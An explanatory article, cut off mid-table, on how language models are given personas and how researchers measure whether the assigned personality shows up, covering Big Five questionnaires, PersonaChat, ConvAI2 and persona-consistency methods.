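# Persona-conditioned language generation: whether language models reliably express the personality they are assigned

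## What a persona is and how its expression is measured

In persona-conditioned language generation, a language model is given a written description of a character, called a persona, and produces text as that character. Developers use personas to build game characters, companion chatbots and tutors with a consistent manner. Social scientists use them to make one model answer a survey as if it were many different people. All of these uses depend on the assigned character appearing in the output, which researchers call the expression of the persona. Different measures of expression often give different answers, so researchers can only describe it relative to a particular measure.

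### Facts and traits

The word "persona" can mean a list of facts or a description of temperament. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave models short self-descriptions with facts such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli" and "I work in an animal shelter". A description of temperament might be "you are introverted and a bit careless". If it is stated as levels of traits, such as high extraversion and low neuroticism, the persona is a personality profile. In practice, facts and temperament mix. PersonaChat, the 2018 dataset that introduced persona-conditioned dialogue, consists of sentences written by crowd workers, and *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) gives "I am very shy" as an example.

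One reply can show that a model has contradicted a fact about its character, for example if the character works in an animal shelter and the model says it teaches chemistry. Checking for introversion takes more than one reply, because a trait is a tendency across many occasions, and introverts do sometimes talk to strangers. The textbook chapter *Traits and Types* reproduces data from the psychologist Fleeson, who followed people's behaviour for two weeks. A typical person's behaviour covered almost the whole of a 7-point scale on every trait, so an agreeable person is sometimes less agreeable than a disagreeable one. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites figures that attribute only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary behaviour to differences between people. The rest comes from the same people acting differently from one moment to the next.

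A single reply is weak evidence about a trait. A researcher needs many outputs, comparison outputs from the same model with the opposite profile or no persona, and an instrument that turns the outputs into a trait score.

### The Big Five and HEXACO

Most of the instruments use the Big Five, a description of personality along five broad dimensions. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces it to 1936, when the psychologists Allport and Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms for describing people from a dictionary. Their theory was that any socially important difference between people will have a word. Later researchers had people rate themselves and each other on much shorter lists, and the ratings repeatedly fell into five groups. The traits therefore summarize how people write and talk about one another, which is one reason to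 expect language models to be good at the Big Five.

John and colleagues match each trait with everyday acts that students high in that trait reported doing more often:

- Extraversion is energy, sociability and assertiveness. An extravert walks up to strangers at a party and introduces herself.
- Agreeableness is warmth, trust and modesty. An agreeable person consoles a friend who is upset.
- Conscientiousness is self-control and planning. A conscientious student double-checks a term paper for typing errors.
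- Neuroticism is a readiness to feel anxious, sad or tense. Someone high in it gets upset when another person is angry with them.
- Openness is the breadth and originality of a person's mental life. An open person learns things for the sheer pleasure of it.

*The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, by Lee and Ashton, describes six traits, adding honesty-humility to the Big Five. People high in honesty-humility avoid manipulating others and do not feel entitled to special status. HEXACO also counts anger as low agreeableness, while the Big Five usually counts it as neuroticism. The HEXACO trait of emotionality includes empathy and sentimental attachment as well as fear and worry.

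### Scoring a questionnaire

The most common instrument is the self-report questionnaire, a list of statements that the respondent rates as true or untrue of itself. The BFI-44 has 44 short items, each completing the phrase "I see myself as someone who", with answers from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO has 300 items in its long form. Each item belongs to one trait, and a trait's score is usually the average of the answers to its items.

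Here is an invented extraversion scale of four items, with one respondent's answers.

| Statement | Answer | Value after scoring |
|---|---|---|
| I start conversations with strangers. | 4 | 4 |
| I like being in a crowd. | 5 | 5 |
| I speak up in meetings. | 3 | 3 |
| I would rather spend the evening alone. | 2 | 4 |

Agreement with the last statement points towards introversion, so the scorer reverses it by subtracting the answer from 6, and the 2 becomes a 4. The four values add up to 16 and the score is 4.0. Reverse-scored items reduce the distortion caused by respondents who agree with everything. Somebody who answers 5 four times gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, which also averages 4.0. If half the items were reversed, the same answers would average 3, the middle of the scale. On the BFI-44, three of the eight extraversion items are reversed. Its scoring instructions also pair opposite items, such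 as "is talkative" and "tends to be quiet", so that a researcher can directly measure a respondent's tendency to agree.

The usual way to have a language model fill in such a form is to put the statement and the options in the prompt and extract a number from the reply, according to *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024). Many chat models decline to give personal opinions, so some researchers tell the model to reply with only a number. Serapio-García and colleagues compared how probable the model made each option ("1", "2" and so on) as the next piece of text and took the most likely one as its answer, without having the model write a reply. They also presented each item on its own, so that earlier items could not influence later ones.

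Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and its construct validity. A questionnaire is reliable if answers to items about the same trait are consistent with each other and a second sitting gives about the same score. Construct validity is how well it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Construct validity requires reliability, but a test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model might agree with every kind-sounding statement because its training rewarded kind-sounding answers. Its agreeableness scores would then be steady but predict little about how it treats a rude customer. Serapio-García and colleagues raise this concern about taking questionnaire scores at face value.

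One check on validity is whether two tests of the same trait agree. Psychologists express agreement as a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. John and colleagues report that, among 829 people, the BFI's scales had an average correlation of 0.77 with those of another Big Five questionnaire. The BFI's internal consistency averaged 0.83 out of a maximum of 1.

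### Measures that do without self-description

A questionnaire records only what a model writes about itself. The other measures start from ordinary text, or from choices.

The simplest way to measure how a persona is expressed is to count words. The program LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) counts how often a text uses words from more than 60 categories. "Mate", "friend" and "talk", for example, count as social words. In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) summarise findings that people higher in neuroticism use "I", "me" and "mine" more often, and that extraverts use more words for positive emotion. These links are modest, and the method ignores context, so it counts the "happy" in "not happy" as a happy word.

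A trained text classifier learns from examples how words relate to traits. Park and colleagues took the status updates of 66,732 Facebook users who had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, reduced their words, phrases and topics to 5,106 numerical features, and fitted one statistical model per trait to predict the questionnaire score. A classifier like this finds patterns that nobody thought to put in a word list. But those patterns come from its training data, in this case Facebook posts from 2009 to 2011, and may not hold in text written by a language model.

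Human judges can read the text and rate the author's personality. Wen and colleagues describe one study in which models wrote short essays in response to everyday scenarios, and recruited readers assessed the personality expressed in them. This is perhaps the most natural test of expression, since the audience is usually human, but it is slow and costs money.

Many recent studies use a second language model as the judge. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reprints a template that instructs the judge to rate a trait in a response from 0 (absent) to 100 (strongly present). Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, had judge models read a life story and fill in a 60-item HEXACO questionnaire on the narrator's behalf. Model judges are far from perfect at inferring real people's personalities. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social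 Media Users* (2023), scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred from Facebook posts correlated at only 0.29 on average with the users' own questionnaires. Wigler and colleagues list other attempts from 2022 to 2026, using various language models and kinds of text, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.53. Judges are also biased, so Wigler and colleagues had theirs score stories that models wrote without a persona, to see what personality the judges attribute by default. Without such a baseline, a high agreeableness rating may come from the judge's bias rather than the text.

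Behavioural tasks score what a model chooses or does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted several from psychology. In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them. Turning over more cards counts as taking more risk. In another task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then answers it again after seeing a user's contrary opinion, and is scored on whether it changes its answer. These tasks have the advantage of not relying on the model's description of itself, but researchers have to decide which trait each one reflects. Han and colleagues, for example, expected extraverts to take more risks because human studies had found that link.

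### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the sentence "You are introverted", it continues the document in some plausible way, perhaps as an introvert's diary or a horoscope. An instruction-tuned model, the kind used in familiar chat products, is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer as an assistant. It treats the same sentence as an instruction, which makes it much easier to give a persona. But it also has a default profile, meaning the trait scores it shows when nobody has assigned a persona. Han and colleagues compared six small base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions' scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions, for every trait except agreeableness. The tuned versions also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and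 lower on neuroticism, so a cold, anxious persona requires a larger change from their default profile than a warm, calm one.

### What "reliably" can mean

If a developer tells a model that it is an introvert, the claim that the model "reliably" expresses introversion could mean any of five things, some harder to achieve than others.

The least demanding form of reliability is getting about the same result when the same prompt is run again. Models can fall short even of this because they normally choose their words partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. Han and colleagues collected 27 answers to each item, using three background prompts, three temperatures and three runs of each combination. People set a fairly high standard for repeatability. Wigler and colleagues cite a study in which 416 people took a HEXACO questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, and their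 two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.92.

A persona should also stay the same when the wording changes. "You are introverted" and "you are quiet and keep to yourself" should produce much the same character, and a questionnaire with options A to E should give the same score as one with options 1 to 5. Consistency across tasks is a stricter requirement, since the model has to rate itself as an introvert, write like one, and also choose the quiet evening when it plans a weekend. In a long conversation, a model that is introverted in its first reply should still be introverted in its fiftieth. Researchers call the weakening or change of a persona during a conversation persona drift.

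The remaining sense concerns all traits at once. A full profile sets levels for five or six traits, and an instruction that raises extraversion may also raise agreeableness. Some spillover is normal, since traits are not fully separate in people either. Park and colleagues found that the average absolute correlation between different traits was 0.19 when questionnaires measured them and 0.29 when a program estimated them from language.

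A model can be reliable in one sense but not in others. A model that answers 5 to every item passes the repetition test. Psychologists use "reliability" to mean the consistency of a test's scores, so a study can report high reliability without showing how the model behaves in, for example, a long conversation.

### How well the measures agree in people

People's questionnaire answers, writing and choices don't agree perfectly, so a model's shouldn't be expected to either. When Park and colleagues tested their Facebook predictor on 4,824 new users, its language-based scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 on average, from 0.35 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.43 for openness. Assuming normal distributions, a correlation of 0.38 means that, of two people picked at random, the one whose writing looks more extraverted will also have the higher questionnaire score about 62%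 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of the gap is measurement error, since the correlation averaged 0.41 for users who had taken a 100-item questionnaire and 0.34 for those who had taken a 20-item one.

Self-reports correlate less strongly with performance on laboratory tasks. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) collected large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlation between people's self-reports and their task performance ranged from 0 to 0.20. Wigler and colleagues estimated that the typical correlation between personality and behavior in economic tasks is about 0.10 to 0.20, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to 53 to 56 times in 100.

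Dang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that many tasks come from experiments designed to make everyone react alike. In the Stroop task, for example, nearly everyone is slower to name the ink colour when the word "GREEN" appears in red. The effect is dependable, but people differ too little for the task to distinguish well between them. The second is that tasks tend to measure a person's best effort in an unusual situation, whereas questionnaires measure how people say they usually behave. For example, people with manipulative or callous personalities do as well as others on dependable tests of empathy but describe themselves as much less empathetic, so they seem able to empathise but not inclined to.

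These figures describe differences among people who had not been told how to behave, so comparing them with results from language models requires care. In a persona study, the researcher assigns the trait, often at one extreme and then the other. A high correlation there shows that the instruction affected the model's output, but it does not show that the model is more consistent than a person. Wigler and colleagues likewise say their own results are not directly comparable with predictions from human writing.

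If assigned traits worked like human ones, opposite profiles should produce a detectable difference on tasks, even though the human correlations are low. With a correlation of 0.15, two people four standard deviations apart on a trait, roughly the most and least extraverted in a group of about fifty, should differ on average by 0.6 standard deviations on the task. About fifty runs under each profile would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

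## Dialogue models given written profiles before instruction tuning

Before language models could take on a character, programmers built characters by hand. *PERSONAGE* (Mairesse and Walker, 2007) describes a program that recommends restaurants and has 29 adjustable parameters, such as how many facts to mention, how favourable they should be and how often to insert "you know" or "err". The settings were based on psychological research into how introverts and extraverts talk. For example, extraverts talk more and complain less, so the extravert settings select more facts about a restaurant and give priority to favourable ones. One recommendation generated with the introvert settings begins "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad" as its rivals. One generated with the extravert settings begins "Basically, actually, I am sure you would like Le Marais" and goes on to the service, the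 atmosphere, the price and the food.

Three expert judges rated how extraverted each recommendation sounded on a 7-point scale, imagining that a friend had made it. The 40 introvert outputs averaged 2.96, the 40 extravert ones averaged 5.98, and 89.2% fell on the intended side of the midpoint. So readers can recognise an assigned trait in a single short text. But somebody had to decide in advance how an extravert would phrase each part of a restaurant recommendation. Mairesse and Walker later presented the generator as a framework for the Big Five in general, though it still depended on hand-set parameters.

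Neural networks trained on chat could reply to anything, but not with a consistent identity. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) shows a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation whose answer to where it lives changes from Los Angeles to Madrid to England depending on how the question is phrased. The model had learned from many people's replies and picked the most likely answer each time.

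To fix this, they gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned during training and used for every word it wrote as that user. Users who wrote alike got similar vectors, so the model could answer "in the UK" for a user who sounded British even if nobody in the training data had asked that user where they lived. The vectors reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real replies, from 47.2 to 42.2. Judges also compared answers from models with and without vectors to pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the user lived in. Excluding ties, they found the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases, a modest gain. One simulated user still said their major was business and then, when asked what they had studied in college, said psychology.

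The network has to learn a speaker vector from a user's past messages, so a developer can't write one for a new character, and nobody can read the vector to find out what the character is like. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, wanted a persona that a developer could set and that would then persist. They chose explicit sentences over what they called "hard-to-interpret latent variables".

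### PersonaChat

To train a model to use such sentences, Zhang and colleagues needed conversations between people with known profiles, so they paid crowdworkers to produce them. One group wrote 1,155 personas of about five sentences, each at most 15 words long. The only example they were given was a vegetarian who likes swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a persona and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. The pairs produced 10,907 dialogues containing 162,064 messages. The researchers reserved 100 personas for validation and 100 for the final test, so models were evaluated on personas that were not in their training data.

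If a profile mentions horses and the right reply does too, a program can find that reply by matching words, without understanding the profile. To discourage this, the chat software rejected messages that copied the profile, and another group of workers rewrote every persona without its main words. For example, "Horses are my favorite animal" became "I am into equestrian sports", and "I am very shy" became "I am not a social person".

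The rewritten personas are a harder test, but they don't test understanding alone. The instructions asked for a related characteristic that the same person might have, so "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". *Partner Matters!* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "I have a turtle named timothy" became "Reptiles make good pets". Even a very good model can't recover the turtle's name from the second sentence alone. Lower scores on rewritten personas therefore reflect both the loss of matching words and the loss of information.

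### How a profile memory works

The simplest way to use a profile is to put it in front of the conversation and treat everything as one text. Zhang and colleagues also built a profile memory, which keeps the profile separate and looks up the sentences relevant to the current topic. The basic version chooses a reply from a list of candidates. It represents each word as a vector and each sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Call the vector for the conversation $q$ and the vectors for the profile sentences $p_1, p_2$ and so on. The model then computes

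$$q^+ = q + \sum_i s_i\,p_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j)}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The formula on the right, a softmax, turns the similarities into attention weights that add up to 1. A profile sentence that resembles the conversation gets a larger weight and contributes more to $q^+$. The model then picks the candidate most similar to $q^+$.

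Here is an invented example with three-number vectors. The first number stands for pets, the second is positive for cats and negative for dogs, and the third stands for writing. (A trained model uses many more numbers, and they have no such tidy meanings.)

| Text | Role | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have any pets? | Conversation | (1, 0, 0) |
| I have two cats. | Profile | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| I write romance novels. | Profile | (0, 0, 1) |
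| My cats keep me busy. | Candidate reply | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| My dog keeps me busy. | Candidate reply | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |

Without the profile, both candidate replies have a similarity of 0.6 to the question, so the model cannot choose between them. The question has a similarity of 0.6 to the profile sentence about cats and 0 to the one about novels, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.65 and 0.35. Adding the weighted profile sentences to the question gives $q^+$ = (1.39, 0.52, 0.35). The reply about cats has a similarity of 0.82 to $q^+$ and the reply about a dog has 0.28, so the model chooses the reply about cats.

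Adding up word vectors probably gives "I have two cats" and "I do not have two cats" similar vectors, because the sentences share most of their words. The memory is good at steering a model towards the topics in its profile, but this does not ensure that what the model says about those topics matches the profile.

The researchers tried two extensions. A key-value version uses $q^+$ to search the training conversations for similar moments, and the replies people gave there influence which reply it chooses. A generative version writes its own reply and applies attention to the profile at every word.

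### Perplexity and hits@1

Zhang and colleagues scored the models on how well they predicted what the human speaker in a test dialogue actually wrote next. For models that write their own replies, the main score was perplexity. If the human reply has $m$ words and the model gave the $i$-th word a probability of $p(w_i)$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(w_i)\right)$$

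Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/40 has a perplexity of 40, as if it were guessing among 40 equally likely words each time. For a two-word reply with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4.

For hits@1, the model sees the real reply mixed with 19 replies from other dialogues and has to rank the real one first. The score is the proportion of times it succeeds, so random guessing gets 0.05. These were the main results:

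| Model | Measure | No persona | Original persona | Rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, profile placed in front | Perplexity | 38.08 | 40.53 | 40.65 |
| Generative profile memory | Perplexity | 38.08 | 34.54 | 38.21 |
| Word-matching baseline | hits@1 | 0.214 | 0.410 | 0.207 |
| Profile memory | hits@1 | 0.318 | 0.509 | 0.354 |
| Key-value profile memory | hits@1 | 0.349 | 0.511 | 0.351 |

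A sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) network processes the input word by word, compresses it into a single state and generates a reply from that state. Placing the profile before the conversation made its predictions worse, perhaps because the extra sentences left less room in the state for the conversation. The generative profile memory model, which could access the profile sentences separately, improved from 38.08 to 34.54.

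The best ranking model's score rose from 0.349 without a persona to 0.511 with the original personas, but was only 0.351 with the rewritten ones. The word-matching baseline nearly doubled its score with the original personas and also lost the whole gain with the rewritten ones, which suggests that much of the improvement came from shared words. The plain profile memory kept a small advantage, scoring 0.354 with the rewritten personas against 0.318 with none, so it had probably learned something about related meanings. Training on the rewritten personas improved its results with both kinds of persona, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model being unable to rely on word overlap.

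Gu and colleagues later tested how well a model could choose the real reply using only the speaker's profile, without seeing the conversation. A model based on BERT, a pre-trained network for reading text, ranked the real reply first 50.6% of the time. The crowdworkers evidently worked their profiles into the chat often, as people might when given five facts and asked to play a part, and a model trained on these dialogues learns to do the same.

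### What conversation partners noticed

Predicting the next sentence in a dialogue is an indirect test of personality, so Zhang and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the models, with 100 dialogues for each model. Afterwards the workers rated fluency, engagingness and consistency from 1 to 5. They also saw two profiles, the model's and one chosen at random, and had to identify the model's.

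| Partner | Engagingness | Consistency | Right profile picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value model without a profile | 3.88 | 3.36 | 59% |
| Key-value model with a profile | 3.50 | 3.44 | 81% |
| Human | 4.25 | 4.36 | 95% |

The workers identified the model's character 81% of the time when it had access to the profile and 59% when it did not, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With 100 dialogues per model, the 22-point gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The 0.08 rise in consistency is well within chance because individual ratings varied so much (the standard deviations were about 1.3). Engagingness fell by 0.38 with the profile.

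Zhang and colleagues also used a simple program to match each speaker's messages to profiles, comparing the true profile with 100 wrong ones. Its error rate was 1.1% for the model with a profile, 51.2% for the model without one, and 5.7% for the human partners of the model with a profile. By this measure, the model with a profile was easier to recognise than the people, but this may only mean that it kept more closely to its profile.

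These results are good for facts, but the tests are a weak measure of traits. A partner who hears about romance novels can pick out the profile that mentions them. Any one of a profile's five sentences can be enough to identify it, so a model can pass without expressing the other four. The consistency question was also about facts, and its example of an inconsistency was "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets".

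In one of the published conversations, the key-value model's profile includes "I am an introvert", "I have two cats" and "I write romance novels". Its first reply includes "I do not have pets". After that it talks mostly about its writing, and when its partner asks whether it is married, it answers that it has no time and must finish a novel. A rater could probably still pick the right profile from the mentions of novels, despite the contradiction about pets. It is much harder to tell whether the model is introverted, because a busy novelist might give the same answer about marriage without being an introvert. PersonaChat had no extraverted version of the same character for comparison, such as Mairesse and Walker had for their restaurant recommendations.

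### ConvAI2 and pre-trained transformers

PersonaChat was the basis of a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report the results in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*. Twenty-three teams entered models, and the organisers tested them on 1,015 new dialogues with 100 new personas.

*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes the system with which the company Hugging Face won on all the automatic scores. The team started with a transformer, a kind of network that can relate each word directly to every earlier word in its input. It had already been trained to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it on PersonaChat for about ten hours on four graphics processors. Its input was the persona sentences followed by the last few messages, with each word marked as coming from the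 persona or from one of the two speakers. The model learned to predict the next word and, at the same time, to tell the real next message from random ones.

Wolf and colleagues' pre-trained transformer had a perplexity of 16.28 on the hidden test, against 29.8 for the organisers' Seq2Seq baseline. It ranked the real reply first 80.7% of the time, against 55.2% for the key-value profile memory. It also did best among the entrants tested on the rewritten personas, where the key-value model's score fell sharply. Putting the profile before the conversation had made the 2018 Seq2Seq model worse, but the pre-trained transformer took almost the same input and needed no separate memory. Wolf and colleagues changed several things at once, so their result doesn't show which change caused the improvement, though pre-training is the most likely. They caution that perplexity may be low partly because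 speakers used stock greetings and copied phrases from their profiles.

Human judges preferred another entry, Lost in Conversation, which was also a pre-trained transformer. After short chats, crowdworkers rated how much they had enjoyed talking to each partner on a scale from 1 to 4. Lost in Conversation scored 3.11, the Hugging Face model 2.68 and humans 3.48. Dinan and colleagues read the logs and found that the Hugging Face model asked too many questions. In 100 conversations, it began a message with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans.

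The judges also had to tell each model's persona from a random one. They were right 98% of the time for Hugging Face, 90% for Lost in Conversation and 96% for humans. A score above the human level may not reflect better conversation, because reciting a profile makes it easy to detect, and Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat their persona sentences almost word for word. Recitation is apparently also tedious to listen to, as the ADAPT Centre's entry scored 93% on this test but only 1.6 for enjoyment.

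F1, an automatic score that counts the words a model's reply shares with the human one, was an even worse measure of quality. The organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6, higher than every entrant, including Hugging Face at 19.5.

### Contradictions

The best ConvAI2 models still contradicted themselves within a few messages. One wrote "i am a professional runner" and later "i'm not very athletic". None of the competition's scores measured such contradictions directly. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) framed detecting them as a classification task, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

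The Dialogue NLI training set contains 310,110 pairs of sentences from PersonaChat. Crowdworkers summarised each persona sentence as a fact in three parts, such as (i, have_pet, dog), and the researchers attached the same facts to matching messages. They then labelled the pairs by rule. Two sentences with the same fact were treated as implying each other, while changing "like" to "dislike", "short" to "tall" or three sisters to four produced a contradiction. They also counted as contradictions pairs that one person would be unlikely to say, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", although somebody could be both. The best classifier was right on 92.45% of the test pairs whose labels human annotators had confirmed.

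Welleck and colleagues used it to correct the key-value profile memory. The dialogue model scores its candidate replies, the classifier compares each candidate with every profile sentence, and a candidate that contradicts the profile loses points according to

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

where $s_i$ is the old score, $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence that there is a contradiction (0 if it finds none), and $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the candidates ranked first and $k$-th. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and $k$ to 10. If the classifier is certain that the top candidate contradicts the profile, the candidate's score drops to that of the tenth.

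To test this, they gave the model 31 candidate replies at a time: the real one, ten that agreed with the profile, ten that contradicted it and ten chosen at random. On questions about what the character has, such as pets or siblings, the model's first choice contradicted the profile 32.5% of the time before the correction and 8.96% after it. For likes and dislikes, the rate fell from 17.6% to 4.1%. The effect was smaller in live conversations. Human judges marked 25% of the original model's messages as contradictions, compared with 16% of the corrected model's, and the share marked as consistent with the persona rose from 27% to 35%. The margins of error, about seven percentage points either way, overlap, so the live test supports the method but leaves the size of the improvement uncertain.

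The problem persisted in larger models. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) gave three of the best persona-trained generators the same test with 31 candidate replies. All three ranked a contradictory reply first much more often than the real one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each list had ten contradictory replies and only one real one. Kim and colleagues also looked at the individual words in the failures. For a character whose profile included "I am a blonde girl with short hair", one model gave "brown" a much higher probability than "blonde" as her hair colour. Across such cases, the contradictory words had an average perplexity of 106.7, compared with 280.1 for the correct ones. These figures cover only cases where the model had already chosen the contradiction, so they do not show how it usually behaves. They do fit the researchers' explanation that the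 models followed general word frequencies and gave too little weight to the profile.

Kim and colleagues' own remedy needed no classifier. The model simulates a listener who guesses, after each word, which of three personas is speaking, and it gives more weight to words that would lead the listener to the right one. "Blonde" then gains weight because it distinguishes this character from the others, even though "brown" is more common. They report fewer contradictions in all three models.

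Other researchers built on the classifier approach. *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference* (2019) used contradiction detection to train the generator to avoid contradictions, rather than filtering them out afterwards. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) introduced a collection of contradictory dialogues, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot, and a detector whose output correlated with human judgements.

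In principle, a contradiction detector can check traits as well as facts. Welleck and colleagues included personality words among their attributes and generated some contradictions from opposites such as "depressed" and "cheerful". A classifier trained this way might flag a message in which a character with "I am very shy" in its profile claimed to be outgoing. It would not flag a shy character who chatted happily to strangers for an hour, because no single message need contradict the profile.

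### Confusing oneself with one's partner

A model can also lose its character by adopting someone else's. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied this in LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game in which each speaker has a named character with a backstory. They trained BlenderBot, Facebook's open-domain chatbot, on about 8,500 LIGHT dialogues. In one example, the model plays a guest who meets a thief in a barn. When the thief greets the guest warmly, the guest replies, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!"

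Crowdworkers talked to each version of the model in 100 conversations and marked every message in which it mistook its identity. The standard model did so in 6.45% of its messages, and 35.1% of its conversations contained at least one such mistake. For human players the figures were 1.34% and 5%.

Giving the model a longer memory did not reduce its errors. It could originally read only the last 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its character description soon dropped out of the input, and an automatic measure of how well it stayed in character fell sharply after the first couple of turns. When the researchers extended the memory to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the whole description and conversation, the error rates were slightly higher, at 7.35% of messages and 38.4% of conversations, though the increase may be due to chance. The model did not reliably use the character description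 even when it was in the input.

In another experiment, researchers trained the model to name the speaker of a message as well as to write replies. It learned to pick the right character out of 427 about 87% of the time, yet its mistakes about its own identity rose to 10% of messages and 49% of conversations. The model could use information about who was speaking to classify messages, but this did not carry over to what it wrote. Tests that compare current models' self-descriptions with their behaviour raise a similar question.

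Two other changes did help. The first made the model reread the character description each time it produced a word, which reduced the errors to 4.00% of messages and 23.8% of conversations in the version with the long memory. This version also scored highest for engagingness, at 4.34 out of 5, so in this setting staying in character and being engaging went together. The second used a separate classifier to judge which character each possible reply sounded like, and the model sent the reply that fitted best. Combining both methods in the version with the short memory gave the lowest error rates, 2.23% of messages and 14.7% of conversations. Shuster and colleagues note that human players were still about three times less likely to make such an error during a conversation.

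### From persona training to instructions

The models trained on PersonaChat and LIGHT learned to use a persona from dialogues in which people had played one. This limited them to the kinds of profile and conversation in the training data, which were mostly a few facts and a polite first meeting, or the inhabitants of a fantasy world. Instruction-tuned models did not need this training. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone could type "You are an introverted novelist with two cats" and get a reply in character from a model that had never trained on PersonaChat's format. Researchers still work on persona training, and *MoCoRP* (2025) builds on PersonaChat and Dialogue NLI, but a written instruction has become the usual way to assign a character.

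When researchers began to assign levels of traits such as extraversion or neuroticism, the older scores also became less useful. Hits@1 measures how often a model picks the real reply from a set of candidates, but there is no one correct reply for an introvert. A contradiction detector works only if the profile makes a claim that a reply can contradict. Researchers therefore turned to the tests that psychologists use on people. Serapio-García and colleagues combined short self-descriptions in the style of PersonaChat with a personality questionnaire.

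## Questionnaires answered under an assigned personality

Jiang, Xu and colleagues were among the first to assign a personality to a language model and then test it with a psychologists' questionnaire, in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (NeurIPS 2023). Their Machine Personality Inventory rewrites Big Five items in the second person, such as "You feel comfortable around people", and the model chooses from five options ranging from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

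They assigned one trait at a time to GPT-3.5. The short version of the prompt was a single sentence of the form "You are an open person". For the long version, they looked up adjectives that psychologists associate with the trait and had GPT-3.5 turn them into a portrait of such a person. The extravert's portrait, for example, describes someone who loves "to be the life of the party". The model then scored as follows on the assigned trait, on a scale from 1 to 5:

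| Assigned trait | No persona | One sentence | Portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

The one-sentence prompt raised the score for every assigned trait except neuroticism, which it lowered. The portrait raised neuroticism, but only to 3.75. Portraits also changed traits that weren't assigned. The extravert portrait raised conscientiousness from 3.83 to 4.54 and cut neuroticism from 3.12 to 1.58.

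A test outside the questionnaire had GPT-3.5 write short essays about everyday situations, such as waiting for a late friend at a party full of strangers. Fifty people judged whether the portraits had moved the essays in the intended direction. They said they had 90% of the time for high extraversion and 92% for low, but only 45% of the time for low conscientiousness, which is about chance.

Jiang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that GPT-3.5 answered about as consistently as a person. Within a trait, GPT-3.5's answers had standard deviations of 1.22 to 1.76, compared with about 1 for people. Alpaca, a much smaller model, did match the human figures. Researchers can also learn little about the quality of a questionnaire from a single completed form. Psychologists judge a questionnaire by how answers vary together across many respondents, so applying their methods to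 a language model requires a way to turn one model into many respondents.

### Turning one model into 1,250 respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues did this with PersonaChat. Their preprint dates from 2023, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, the most recent being GPT-4o in its August 2024 version. Each prompt has five parts:

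| Part | Example | Versions |
|---|---|---|
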